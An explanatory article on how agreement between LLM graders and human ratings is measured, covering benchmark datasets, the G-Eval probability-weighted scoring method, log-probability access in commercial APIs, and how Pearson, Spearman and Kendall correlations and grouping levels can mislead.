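# Agreement between automatic LLM graders and human raters: how it is measured, and the G-Eval scoring method

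## What does it mean for an automatic grader to agree with people?

Natural-language generation is the branch of computing in which programs write text, such as summaries, translations, conversational replies, and descriptions of data. Since about 2023, researchers and developers have used large language models to grade such text as well as write it. An LLM grader, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "LLM evaluator", is a language model prompted to score a text or compare two texts.

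In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tracked the rapid spread of LLM graders across 3,334 papers from four language-processing conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM grader. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% asked people to evaluate the text. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an LLM grader against human ratings. Researchers who justify a grader usually show that its scores agree with people's, but "agree" can mean several things, and a grader may agree with people in one sense but not another.

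Generated text is hard to score because there is seldom one right answer. Two good summaries of an article may have hardly a sentence in common. A summary can also be well organized but get a fact wrong, and a single quality score hides that difference. People can weigh all this, but they are slow and expensive. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) observed in *USR* that dialogue researchers typically used automatic metrics during development and kept human evaluation for the final version of a model.

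### Scoring text against a model answer

For a long time those metrics were mostly reference-based, meaning that they compared the program's output with a reference answer written by a person. BLEU (2002), a metric for machine translation, measures what share of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced measures that count the word sequences and word pairs a summary shares with summaries written by people.

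Counting matching words takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't measure meaning. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, gave the example "I am writing my paper in Vancouver." Inserting "not" after "am" reverses the meaning but keeps all seven original words and five of the six pairs of neighboring words, so a word-overlap metric would give the false version a nearly perfect score.

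Dialogue has the opposite problem, because a good reply may share almost no words with the reference. If one person suggests seeing a movie, the other can accept, decline or propose something else. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) reported that word-overlap metrics had a small positive correlation with human judgments on casual Twitter conversations and none on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. These metrics are also easy to game. Mehri and Eskenazi used a string of the ten most common tokens in a dialogue dataset (a full stop, "the", "that" and so on) as the reply to everything. It scored 25.6 on a standard word-overlap measure, 3.6 points above a model trained on the task.

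A reference summary can itself be poor, which makes closeness to it a doubtful sign of quality. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts gave reference summaries of news articles an average of 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, and gave those by BART, a summarization model of the time, an average of 4.18. Many of the references were bullet points run together, and some contained click-bait for other articles. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* that people overwhelmingly preferred summaries by the language model GPT-3, and that the automatic metrics then available could not evaluate those summaries reliably, whether or not the metrics used a reference.

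A reference-free grader looks at the text, and usually its source, without a model answer. Some early ones were smaller models with special training. UniEval, from *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022), answered yes-or-no questions about a text. Its developers trained it on good texts and on copies they had deliberately damaged, for example by swapping in a sentence from another summary. A large language model needs no such training, only a written description of the quality it is grading. This is useful for a new task, where nobody has written references yet. Yang and colleagues found that the older metrics BLEU and ROUGE are still widely used, mostly alongside the newer methods.

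### What an LLM grader receives and returns

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, divided a grader's prompt into four parts: a description of the task, a definition of the criterion (the quality being rated, such as coherence) with its scale, the text to grade, and a closing sentence that asks for the rating. The text usually comes with its source, such as the article behind a summary or the conversation before a reply. It sometimes also comes with a reference, which an LLM grader can use but does not need. The grader may return a number alone or a number with an explanation.

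Some automatic graders score a single text, and others pick the better of two. *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives sample prompts for both. In single-text grading, the model is given a source and one text, and it scores the text from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). In pairwise grading, it is given a source and two texts, and it chooses the better one.

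The choice between scoring texts singly and comparing them in pairs affects how the results can be used. Single scores can be averaged across a system's outputs or compared with a pass mark. A pairwise comparison can separate two texts that would both have scored 4, but it doesn't show whether either is good. Comparing every pair also takes more work. For 16 summaries of one article, it requires 120 comparisons, while scoring them singly requires only 16 scores.

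Some graders use the probabilities that a language model computes as it produces text, as well as the number it prints. The model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

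Suppose a model is prompted to score a summary from 1 to 5, and it gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.50 and the digit 4 a probability of 0.45. If the software picks the most probable token, the score is 3. A second summary, with 0.50 on 3 and 0.45 on 2, also gets a 3 despite the different probabilities. The G-Eval scoring method (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses these probabilities to produce scores between the whole numbers.

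When the prompt asked for a single digit, Qwen2.5 models were very unlikely to write anything else. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that the five digits together always held at least 99.97% of the probability in this family of models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect.

### How researchers test a grader

Evaluating an evaluation method is known as meta-evaluation. People first rate a set of texts on some criterion, usually several people per text, and the researchers average their ratings. The grader then scores the same texts on the same criterion. This gives two columns of numbers, one row per text, and a statistic summarizes how closely the columns match. (With a pairwise grader, one can count how often it picks the text that people picked.)

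Human ratings cost more to collect than automatic scores. Once a set of human ratings is released, other researchers can test any number of graders against it, so they often reuse the same few datasets. Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on three of them.

**SummEval** is the collection that Fabbri and colleagues built from 100 news articles by CNN and the Daily Mail. Sixteen summarization systems each summarized every article, which makes 1,600 summaries. Five crowdworkers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

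- coherence: whether the sentences build into an organized whole;
- consistency: whether the source article supports every statement;
- fluency: whether the individual sentences are well formed;
- relevance: whether the summary picks out the important content and leaves out the rest.

Later papers sometimes misreport the number of raters. Chiang and Lee, for example, give three crowdworkers and two experts. There were three experts, all of whom had written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. They rated in two rounds, and in the second they could see one another's scores and reviewed any of their own that were far from a colleague's. The experts' and crowdworkers' average ratings were almost unrelated, and Fabbri and colleagues tested automatic metrics against the experts' ratings alone.

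**Topical-Chat** is a large collection of conversations between people, but in this literature the name usually means the ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi gathered for a small part of it. They took 60 dialogue contexts, each with a fact for the reply to draw on, and six responses to each context. Four responses came from a single model under different settings, one came from the original conversation, and one was written by a person for the study. Three dialogue researchers rated each of the 360 responses. They used a 1-to-3 scale for whether a response is natural, is interesting and continues the conversation, 0 or 1 for whether it is understandable and uses the fact, and a 1-to-5 scale for overall quality. The UniEval paper renamed the criteria, and later work mostly uses four of them under the new names: naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. "Coherence" here means that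 a reply fits the conversation before it, which differs from its meaning in SummEval.

**QAGS** is a dataset of human ratings of factual consistency, which Wang and colleagues collected to test a metric of the same name. It covers 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 from XSum, a dataset whose reference summaries are the opening sentences of news articles. Three crowdworkers marked each sentence of a summary as consistent with the article or not. The summary's score is the share of its sentences that the majority marked as consistent. A three-sentence summary with one inconsistent sentence therefore gets 0.67, and a one-sentence summary can only get 0 or 1.

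All three datasets are old by the field's standards, which affects what they can test. SummEval's systems date from 2017 to 2019. Fabbri and colleagues cited earlier work in which standard metrics agreed on weak summaries but diverged widely on better ones. In Topical-Chat, the two human replies averaged 4.25 and 4.80 for overall quality, while none of the model's four averages was above 2.76. A grader could get much of that order right just by distinguishing human replies from those of a weak model. Good results on these datasets are some evidence that a grader works, but it may not do as well at the harder job of ranking several strong texts.

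### Same order, same values or same decision

Suppose people score four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an automatic grader scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each of the grader's scores is one point below the human score, but the grader ranks the summaries in the same order as people do. That is enough for picking the best of several drafts. Most published claims of agreement refer to this kind of match, because the usual statistic is a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignores a constant difference between them.

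If an editor publishes every summary that scores 4 or more, two of the four pass by the human ratings but only one passes by the grader's. The grader puts the summaries in the same order as people do, but this use requires the scores themselves to match. Conversely, a grader can match most of the human scores without distinguishing between summaries. If people give nine summaries a 5 and one a 4, a grader that always gives a 5 matches nine of the ten scores. Real ratings do cluster like this in SummEval, where the experts' average consistency score was above 4.9 out of 5 for several systems.

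Researchers often care about neither the order nor the values of single texts. They want to know which of two systems writes better, and for that they compare averages. Here are invented scores for two systems that have each summarized the same three articles:

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X, human rating | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| System X, grader's score | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
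| System Y, human rating | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| System Y, grader's score | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The grader gets all six values wrong, and on the first two articles it picks the wrong summary. Its averages still equal the human ones, so it also rates X as better. Errors on single texts can cancel out over many texts. They do not cancel if they consistently favor one system, as when a grader gives extra points for some habit of that system's writing. Such a grader can agree closely with people on most texts and still choose the wrong system.

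Correlation with human ratings can differ greatly between the levels, as it did for Mehri and Eskenazi's own metric. On Topical-Chat, its correlation was 0.42 across individual responses and 1.0 across systems, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. There were only a handful of systems to rank, and a perfect order is much easier to reach with a handful than with 360 responses. Someone who saw only the 1.0 might trust the metric to judge a single response, but the 0.42 gives little reason to do so.

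## How does G-Eval turn a written criterion into a score?

G-Eval consists of a prompt and a rule for turning a language model's answer into a number. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft tested it with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### The prompt

The prompt for grading coherence in SummEval has five parts, in this order:

1. a task introduction, which tells the model that it will receive one summary of a news article and must rate it on one measure;
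2. the criterion, with its name, its scale (1 to 5) and a definition;
3. the evaluation steps, a short list of instructions for applying the criterion;
4. the article and the summary;
5. a form with the heading "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and a single line, "Coherence:", which the model has to complete.

Much of the prompt reads like instructions for a human rater. The introduction includes the request "Please keep this document open while reviewing", which has little relevance to a language model. The definition of coherence comes from a question that human assessors answered at DUC, a series of summarization evaluations.

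People write the introduction and the criterion, and the model writes the evaluation steps. Liu and colleagues gave the model both, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:". For coherence, it produced three steps: read the article and identify its topic and key points; check whether the summary covers them and presents them in a clear and logical order; and assign a score from 1 to 5. The researchers then included these steps in the prompt for every summary.

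G-Eval's steps are general instructions that the model writes once per criterion, before it is given any article or summary, and reuses for all 1,600 summaries in SummEval. Liu and colleagues call the steps an "auto chain-of-thought", which can mislead because a chain of thought usually means reasoning that a model writes about a particular problem before answering it. When the model grades a summary, it gives the score without writing any analysis first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the steps can help to explain the results, but they show only what the model was told to look for, not why one summary got a 2 and another a 4.

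Because the same steps go into every prompt, a flaw in them affects every score. The second coherence step includes checking whether the summary covers the article's key points, which SummEval counts as relevance, so a well-organized summary that leaves out something important could lose points for coherence. In the paper's diagram of the method, the third step also gives a scale of 1 to 10 with 5 as the highest score, while the full prompt in the appendix gives a scale of 1 to 5. Reading the steps before grading with them can catch such errors.

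The prompt for engagingness, one of the Topical-Chat criteria, has a similar mismatch. Its last evaluation step is to explain the rating briefly, but its form takes only scores. An explanation written after the score could not have influenced it anyway, since a language model computes each token from the text before it. The published prompt for factual consistency on QAGS has no evaluation steps or numerical scale. It ends with a question about whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how they turned the answers into scores.

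### From a single digit to a weighted score

The simplest way to get a score from the completed form is to take the digit the model writes, but Liu and colleagues saw two problems with this. On some tasks, the model gave nearly every text the same score, such as a 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, and scores that hardly vary can't track differences in human ratings. The model also usually answered in whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied.

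With only five possible scores, some of a SummEval article's 16 summaries must tie. Even if the model spreads its scores as evenly as possible, 18 of the 120 pairs tie. If it gives 12 of the summaries a 3, those 12 alone make 66 tied pairs.

The remedy was to use the probability of every possible score, and not only the digit that the model writes:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

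Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores on the scale and $p(s_i)$ is the probability the model gives to each. The result is the average of the possible scores, weighted by probability. Take two summaries with these invented probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.10 |
| Summary B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.38 |

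For summary A the sum is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.50 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.10. Both summaries have the same most likely score, but the model puts more probability on 4 and 5 for summary B, and the weighted score ranks B higher.

Weighting each possible score by its probability breaks most ties, but it does less to separate scores that cluster together. Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.98 on a 3 for two summaries, with the other 0.02 on a 4 for one and on a 2 for the other. Their weighted scores are 3.02 and 2.98. The summaries can now be ranked, but both scores are still close to 3, and finding out whether such small differences are meaningful requires a comparison with human ratings. The average also doesn't show the model's confidence. A probability of 1 on a 3 gives a score of 3, and so does a probability of 0.5 on each of 1 and 5.

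### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

The version of GPT-3.5 that Liu and colleagues used returned its token probabilities. GPT-4 did not at the time, so they had it answer each prompt 20 times and used the share of answers giving each score as an estimate of that score's probability. If 11 answers give a 3 and 9 give a 4, the estimated probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and the final score is 3.45, the average of the 20 answers.

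G-Eval samples the 20 answers at a temperature of 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the software draws each token, and a setting of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so 20 answers would provide little more information than one.

Averaging 20 answers gives only a rough estimate of the exact weighted score. For either summary in the table, the average has a standard error of about 0.2, so it is typically off by about that much. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.27, which is about as large as the true gap of 0.28. As a result, the sampled averages would put the two summaries in the wrong order roughly 13% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

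A sampling error of 0.2 per summary shrinks to about 0.02 when scores are averaged over the 100 summaries that each system contributed to SummEval. Someone comparing systems can therefore mostly ignore the error, but it still matters when choosing the better of two drafts.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Even when a model returns its probabilities, the formula gives a proper average only if the probabilities of the scores add up to 1. They may not, because the model can also assign some probability to other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence. For example, if it assigns 0.10 to a score of 2, 0.40 to a 3, 0.30 to a 4, and the remaining 0.20 to various words, the weighted sum is 2.6. This is too low because the missing 0.20 counts as a score of zero. The usual correction is to renormalize by dividing by the total probability of the scores, which gives 2.6 / 0.80 = 3.25.

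Narayanan did this with the open-weight Qwen2.5 models, and the correction hardly mattered because the digits already held almost all the probability. The software ran the model once over each prompt and read the probabilities of the five digits at the point where the answer would begin, without generating any text. Narayanan also checked that each digit was a single token. A 1-to-10 scale needs more care because some models split 10 into "1" and "0", so its first token is the same as a score of 1.

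Commercial interfaces that return probabilities usually give them as logarithms ("logprobs"), and only for the few most likely tokens at each position. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes a way to calculate a score from these. ChatGPT had to rate a research article as 1*, 2*, 3* or 4* and then stop. One answer, "Score: 3*", consisted of five tokens, and only the fourth, "3", gave the score. The method takes the five most likely tokens at that position, converts their logarithms back into probabilities and rescales the probabilities of the score tokens to sum to 1. If these are 0.6 for a 4, 0.2 for a 3 and 0.2 for a 2, the weighted average is 3.4. Any score outside the top five is given a probability of zero.

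All this becomes harder if the model explains itself before it gives the score. The probabilities then depend on the explanation it happened to write. In one run it might notice an error and become almost certain of a 2, and in another it might miss the error and become almost certain of a 4. Either run alone looks confident. *G-VEval* (2024), which adapted the method to image and video captions, gives the full formula:

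$$p(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p(i \mid R_j) \times p(R_j)$$

The probability of score $i$ is the average of its probabilities after each possible explanation $R_j$, weighted by how likely the model is to write that explanation. There are too many possible explanations to list, so G-VEval uses only one. This approximation is good only if the expected score hardly changes from one explanation to the next, as the G-VEval experiments found with GPT-4o. The original G-Eval form avoids the problem by having the model give the score first.

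### Which models return token probabilities in late 2026?

Most leading models now reason before they answer, and their developers have mostly stopped returning token probabilities for them.

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, still lists log probabilities as an optional output, but not every model supports them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for them unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. Developers can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. Its November entry on the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol does not mention log probabilities.

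A model that returns log probabilities may still not return enough of them for G-Eval. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token the model had chosen, but in one user's tests they produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. G-Eval needs those alternatives because the chosen digit's probability does not show how the remaining probability is divided among them.

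Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had previously worked were failing with a message that the model did not support log probabilities. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug, and was told that the change was intentional and that the 3.X models no longer return them.

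Anthropic's compatibility layer lets developers use its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log probabilities and returns one answer per request, so 20 samples take 20 requests. Anthropic intends the layer mainly for testing and recommends its native interface for most other uses.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of each score directly, and some of OpenAI's smaller models may also allow this with reasoning off. With models that return no probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra, users can ask several times and average the scores, as Liu and colleagues did in 2023. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 1, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow that, so the share of answers giving each score may not match the model's own probabilities. If a model reasons before scoring,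 it reasons afresh for each answer, so the average also reflects variation in the reasoning, which a single set of probabilities would miss.

### Earlier methods: GPTScore and UniEval

G-Eval uses the probability of each score. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, had used the probability of the graded text itself. Their prompt for fluency has the form "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text", followed by the article and then the summary. The model doesn't write a summary or give a rating. The software reads off how probable the model finds each token of the existing summary, on the assumption that a better text is a more probable continuation of the prompt:

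$$\text{GPTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, T)$$

Here $h_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a text with $m$ tokens, $h_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is the prompt, which contains the task, the criterion and the source. The weight $w_t$ is the same for every token.

A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69 before weighting, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.61. One surprising word can lower a summary's score as much as six or seven ordinary ones, even if the word is well chosen. The scores are never above zero and have no lower limit, so they can rank texts but can't be read as marks out of 5.

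Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore with 19 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters. They found that describing the task and the criterion in the prompt could make the scores more reliable. A GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback did worse in most settings than an earlier version, and they called for more work on why. Unlike G-Eval, GPTScore needs the probabilities that a model assigns to text it did not write. The log probabilities that OpenAI's current interface returns are for text the model itself writes.

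UniEval, the specially trained grader from *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, is closer to G-Eval. For the question "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", for example, it computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" has 0.14, the score is 0.3. This is the same calculation as G-Eval's with renormalization, on a scale with two values, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

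UniEval differs mainly in its training. It starts from T5, a much smaller model than GPT-4. Its developers first trained it on about 185,000 yes-or-no examples from related tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then trained it on 30,000 examples per criterion, half of them good texts and half damaged ones. They changed names and numbers or replaced words with their opposites to damage consistency, and repeated, deleted or shuffled a stretch of words to damage fluency. They did not use human quality ratings, which were too expensive to collect on that scale. Liu and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the metrics in UniEval's group as having learned from human ratings of summaries.

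Because UniEval is trained to distinguish good texts from damaged ones, a score of 0.5 may reflect the model's uncertainty about which kind a text is rather than middling quality. G-Eval's scale has a value for middling quality, and a user can change the criterion by rewriting the prompt. The standard way to add a criterion to UniEval was to devise a new kind of damage and retrain the model, though its developers reported good results on some criteria it had not been trained on, using only a new question.

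## What do correlation coefficients show about agreement, and what do they hide?

Mehri and Eskenazi got correlations of both 0.42 and 1.0 for the same metric because they used different sets of scores. The choice of coefficient also matters, since the three usual ones can give quite different values for the same scores. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, observed that researchers often make both choices by convention, and that some don't clearly describe how they grouped the scores.

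### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Plot each text as a point, with its human rating along the bottom and the grader's score up the side. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(z_i-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (z_i-\bar{z})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the grader's score for text $i$, $z_i$ is the human rating, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{z}$ are their averages. A value of 1 means all the points lie on a rising line, −1 means they all lie on a falling line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

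Spearman's *ρ* (rho) is Pearson's *r* calculated on ranks instead of scores. Texts with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they would have taken. Many papers give a shortcut, $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a text's two ranks and $n$ is the number of texts. The shortcut is exact only if there are no ties.

Kendall's *τ* (tau) is based on pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if the grader and the people put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Let $C$ and $D$ be the numbers of such pairs. The rest are ties: $T_x$ pairs tie only in the grader's scores, $T_z$ only in the human ratings, and $T_{xz}$ in both. The versions of tau differ in what they do with the ties:

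$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{C+D+T_x+T_z+T_{xz}} \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_z)}} \qquad \tau_{\text{no ties}} = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Tau-a divides by the total number of pairs, tau-b partly adjusts for ties, and a third version drops every tied pair. Without ties, all three are equal, and a tau of 0.8 means that 90% of the pairs are in the same order and 10% are reversed.

Suppose people and a grader score five texts as follows:

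| | Text A | Text B | Text C | Text D | Text E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Grader's score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Human rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Grader's rank | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

For Pearson's *r*, the products of the differences from the averages add up to 3, and the squared differences add up to 1.2 for the grader and 10 for the people. The result is 3 / √12 = 0.866. Spearman's *ρ* is also 0.866, because the grader used only two scores and ranking merely relabels them. (The shortcut gives 0.875.)

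Five texts make ten pairs. The grader puts six in the right order, gets none wrong and ties four. Tau-a is 6/10 = 0.6, tau-b is 6 / √(10 × 6) = 0.775, and tau computed without the tied pairs is 6/6 = 1.0. A paper could report any of the three as "Kendall's tau". Tau-b is the most common in recent work.

### Shifted scores and outliers

Adding 1 to every score the grader gave, or doubling every score, would leave all these coefficients unchanged. A grader that gave the five texts 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 would correlate perfectly with the human raters by every formula.

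*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) gives a real example of such a shift between two LLM graders that scored the same 595 outputs. Their scores had a correlation of 0.895, yet Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.122 higher than DeepSeek v3.2 on average. That gap was larger than the standard deviation of the differences, 0.090. The paper reasonably takes the high correlation as a sign that the graders rank outputs consistently, but the graders are not interchangeable when the score itself matters.

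Pearson's *r* also depends on the spacing of the scores, which the other two coefficients ignore. If a grader gives the five texts 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5, the order is perfect and *ρ* and *τ* are both 1, but *r* is only 0.75. This sensitivity is useful if the size of a difference matters, but it also lets a single extreme text dominate the result. If humans rate four texts 1, 2, 1 and 2 and the grader scores them 1, 1, 2 and 2, all three coefficients are 0. Adding one excellent text that both rate 5 raises *r* to 0.91, *ρ* to 0.56 and tau-b to 0.5, although the grader is no better at distinguishing the first four.

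*Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) describes two metrics from a 2012 competition for machine-translation metrics. They tied for the highest Spearman correlation for Spanish-to-English systems, 0.965, but their Pearson correlations were 0.881 and 0.971. Most of the gap came from the system that people rated lowest.

### Ties can raise a grader's correlation

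In the five-text example, suppose a second grader gives finer scores that break the four ties and keep the order of the other six pairs. If it orders all four new pairs correctly, tau is 1. With one wrong, tau is 0.8, and with two wrong, it is 0.6. The grader that tied those pairs had a tau-b of 0.775, so the second grader must order at least three of the four correctly for a higher coefficient.

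Ordering the four tied pairs by coin toss would give an average tau of 0.6. To match the 0.775 from leaving them tied, a grader has to order such pairs correctly about 72% of the time on average. A grader that gets 65% right does better than chance and would be more useful for choosing between two drafts, but its tau-b would be lower than if it had left the pairs tied. This complicates comparing G-Eval's weighted scores with whole-number scores, and Liu and colleagues attribute some odd Kendall results to the treatment of ties.

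Ties in the human ratings cause a different problem. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) gave an example with six texts that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, getting only the last pair wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, separating all six pairs that people tied. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. Tau without ties gives the second metric a perfect 1.0 because it drops the six pairs that the metric got wrong. Under tau-a, even an exact copy of the human scores would get only 0.6.

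The choice between versions of Kendall's tau can greatly change a grader's rank. GEMBA is a set of LLM graders for translation, and its GPT-4 version gave equal scores to about 70% of the translation pairs in an English-to-German dataset. Among 18 metrics, including a dummy that gave every translation the same score, it ranked first by tau-b and 15th by an older version of tau that counts a metric's ties as mistakes.

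A grader can also raise its average correlation by giving every text in a group the same score. The correlation is undefined when one side's scores are all equal, so researchers leave that group out of the average. The groups left out are often the hard ones, where the texts are close in quality. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag rounded a strong translation metric's scores into a few wide bands, and its average tau-b rose sharply as the correlation became undefined for more groups. In the English-to-German data, MaTESe, a metric with many ties, scored higher than the strong metric, 0.281 to 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered 773 source sentences, compared with 1,133 for the other metric. On the 773 they had in common, MaTESe scored lower, 0.281 to 0.296.

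The remedy that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed is pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs for which the grader gives the same verdict as people, with a tie as one of the possible verdicts:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{C+T_{xz}}{C+D+T_x+T_z+T_{xz}}$$

In the six-text example, pairwise accuracy is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second. It can be computed for every group, so none drop out. A metric with fine-grained scores almost never predicts an exact tie, so a step called tie calibration finds the threshold that maximizes accuracy on the test data and treats any smaller difference between two scores as a tie. GPT-4 GEMBA ranked sixth by this measure.

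The threshold may not carry over to new data. For Chinese-to-English translation, the best threshold for 2021 did not suit the 2022 data, perhaps because people tied 23% of pairs in one year and 41% in the other. How reliable human ties are also depends on how people gave their ratings. In the translation data, professionals marked and weighted individual errors, so a tie often meant that neither translation had errors. Gao and colleagues point out that ties on a coarse 1-to-5 scale may be less reliable, since two texts that both get a 4 need not be equally good.

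There is still no single standard measure of agreement. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), which describes a competition for automatic graders, used pairwise accuracy with ties, Spearman's *ρ* and a version of Kendall's *τ* that accounts for ties.

### Four grouping levels

The scores in a dataset like SummEval form a grid, with a row for each of $N$ systems and a column for each of $M$ inputs. Write $X$ for the grid of the grader's scores, $Z$ for the grid of human ratings, and $c$ for any of the coefficients. The row $X_{i\cdot}$ holds the scores for system $i$, the column $X_{\cdot j}$ holds the scores on input $j$, and $\bar{X}$ lists the systems' average scores; the same goes for $Z$. Gao and colleagues distinguish four ways to calculate a correlation from the grid:

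$$\begin{aligned}
C_{\text{global}} &= c(X, Z) \\
C_{\text{input}} &= \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c(X_{\cdot j}, Z_{\cdot j}) \\
C_{\text{item}} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(X_{i\cdot}, Z_{i\cdot}) \\
C_{\text{system}} &= c(\bar{X}, \bar{Z})
\end{aligned}$$

In SummEval, these work as follows:

- **global level:** one correlation over all 1,600 summaries;
- **input level:** a correlation over the 16 summaries of each article, averaged over the 100 articles;
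- **item level:** a correlation over the 100 summaries by each system, averaged over the 16 systems;
- **system level:** one correlation over the 16 systems' average scores.

Papers use different and sometimes conflicting names for these levels. Chiang and Lee call the global level "dataset-level" and the input level "document-level", while summarization researchers often call the input level "summary-level". *Ties Matter* calls the input level "group-by-item" and uses "group-by-system" for what Gao and colleagues call the item level.

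Here are invented scores for three systems. Each cell gives the human rating and then the grader's score:

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 5, 5 | 4, 2 | 3, 2 | 4, 3.00 |
| System Y | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 2.67 |
| System Z | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 2.33 |

At the system level, Pearson's *r* is 1.00, so the grader ranks the systems correctly and the gaps between them are in proportion. At the input level, the correlation is 1 for the first article and −0.87 for each of the other two, which averages −0.24. On articles 2 and 3, the grader rates system Z's summary above system X's, although people rated Z's the worst both times. The grader's system averages correlate with the human averages only because its scores for the summaries of article 1 are so far apart. The global correlation is 0.27, and the item-level correlation is exactly 0.

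Someone who wants to pick the best of several summaries of an article needs a grader with a high correlation at the input level. The system level is more relevant to deciding which system to use. The global level is closest to the task of flagging the weakest texts in a mixed pile, because the grader must compare texts with different sources.

A high correlation with human ratings on single responses doesn't guarantee a high correlation on whole systems, or the reverse. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that tests at these two levels ranked LLM graders very differently. Correlations are often higher at the system level, but not always. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) collected human judgments for 25 summarization systems, 11 of which copied sentences from the article. For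 those 11, most metrics were better at comparing summaries than systems.

### Easy comparisons inflate system-level correlations

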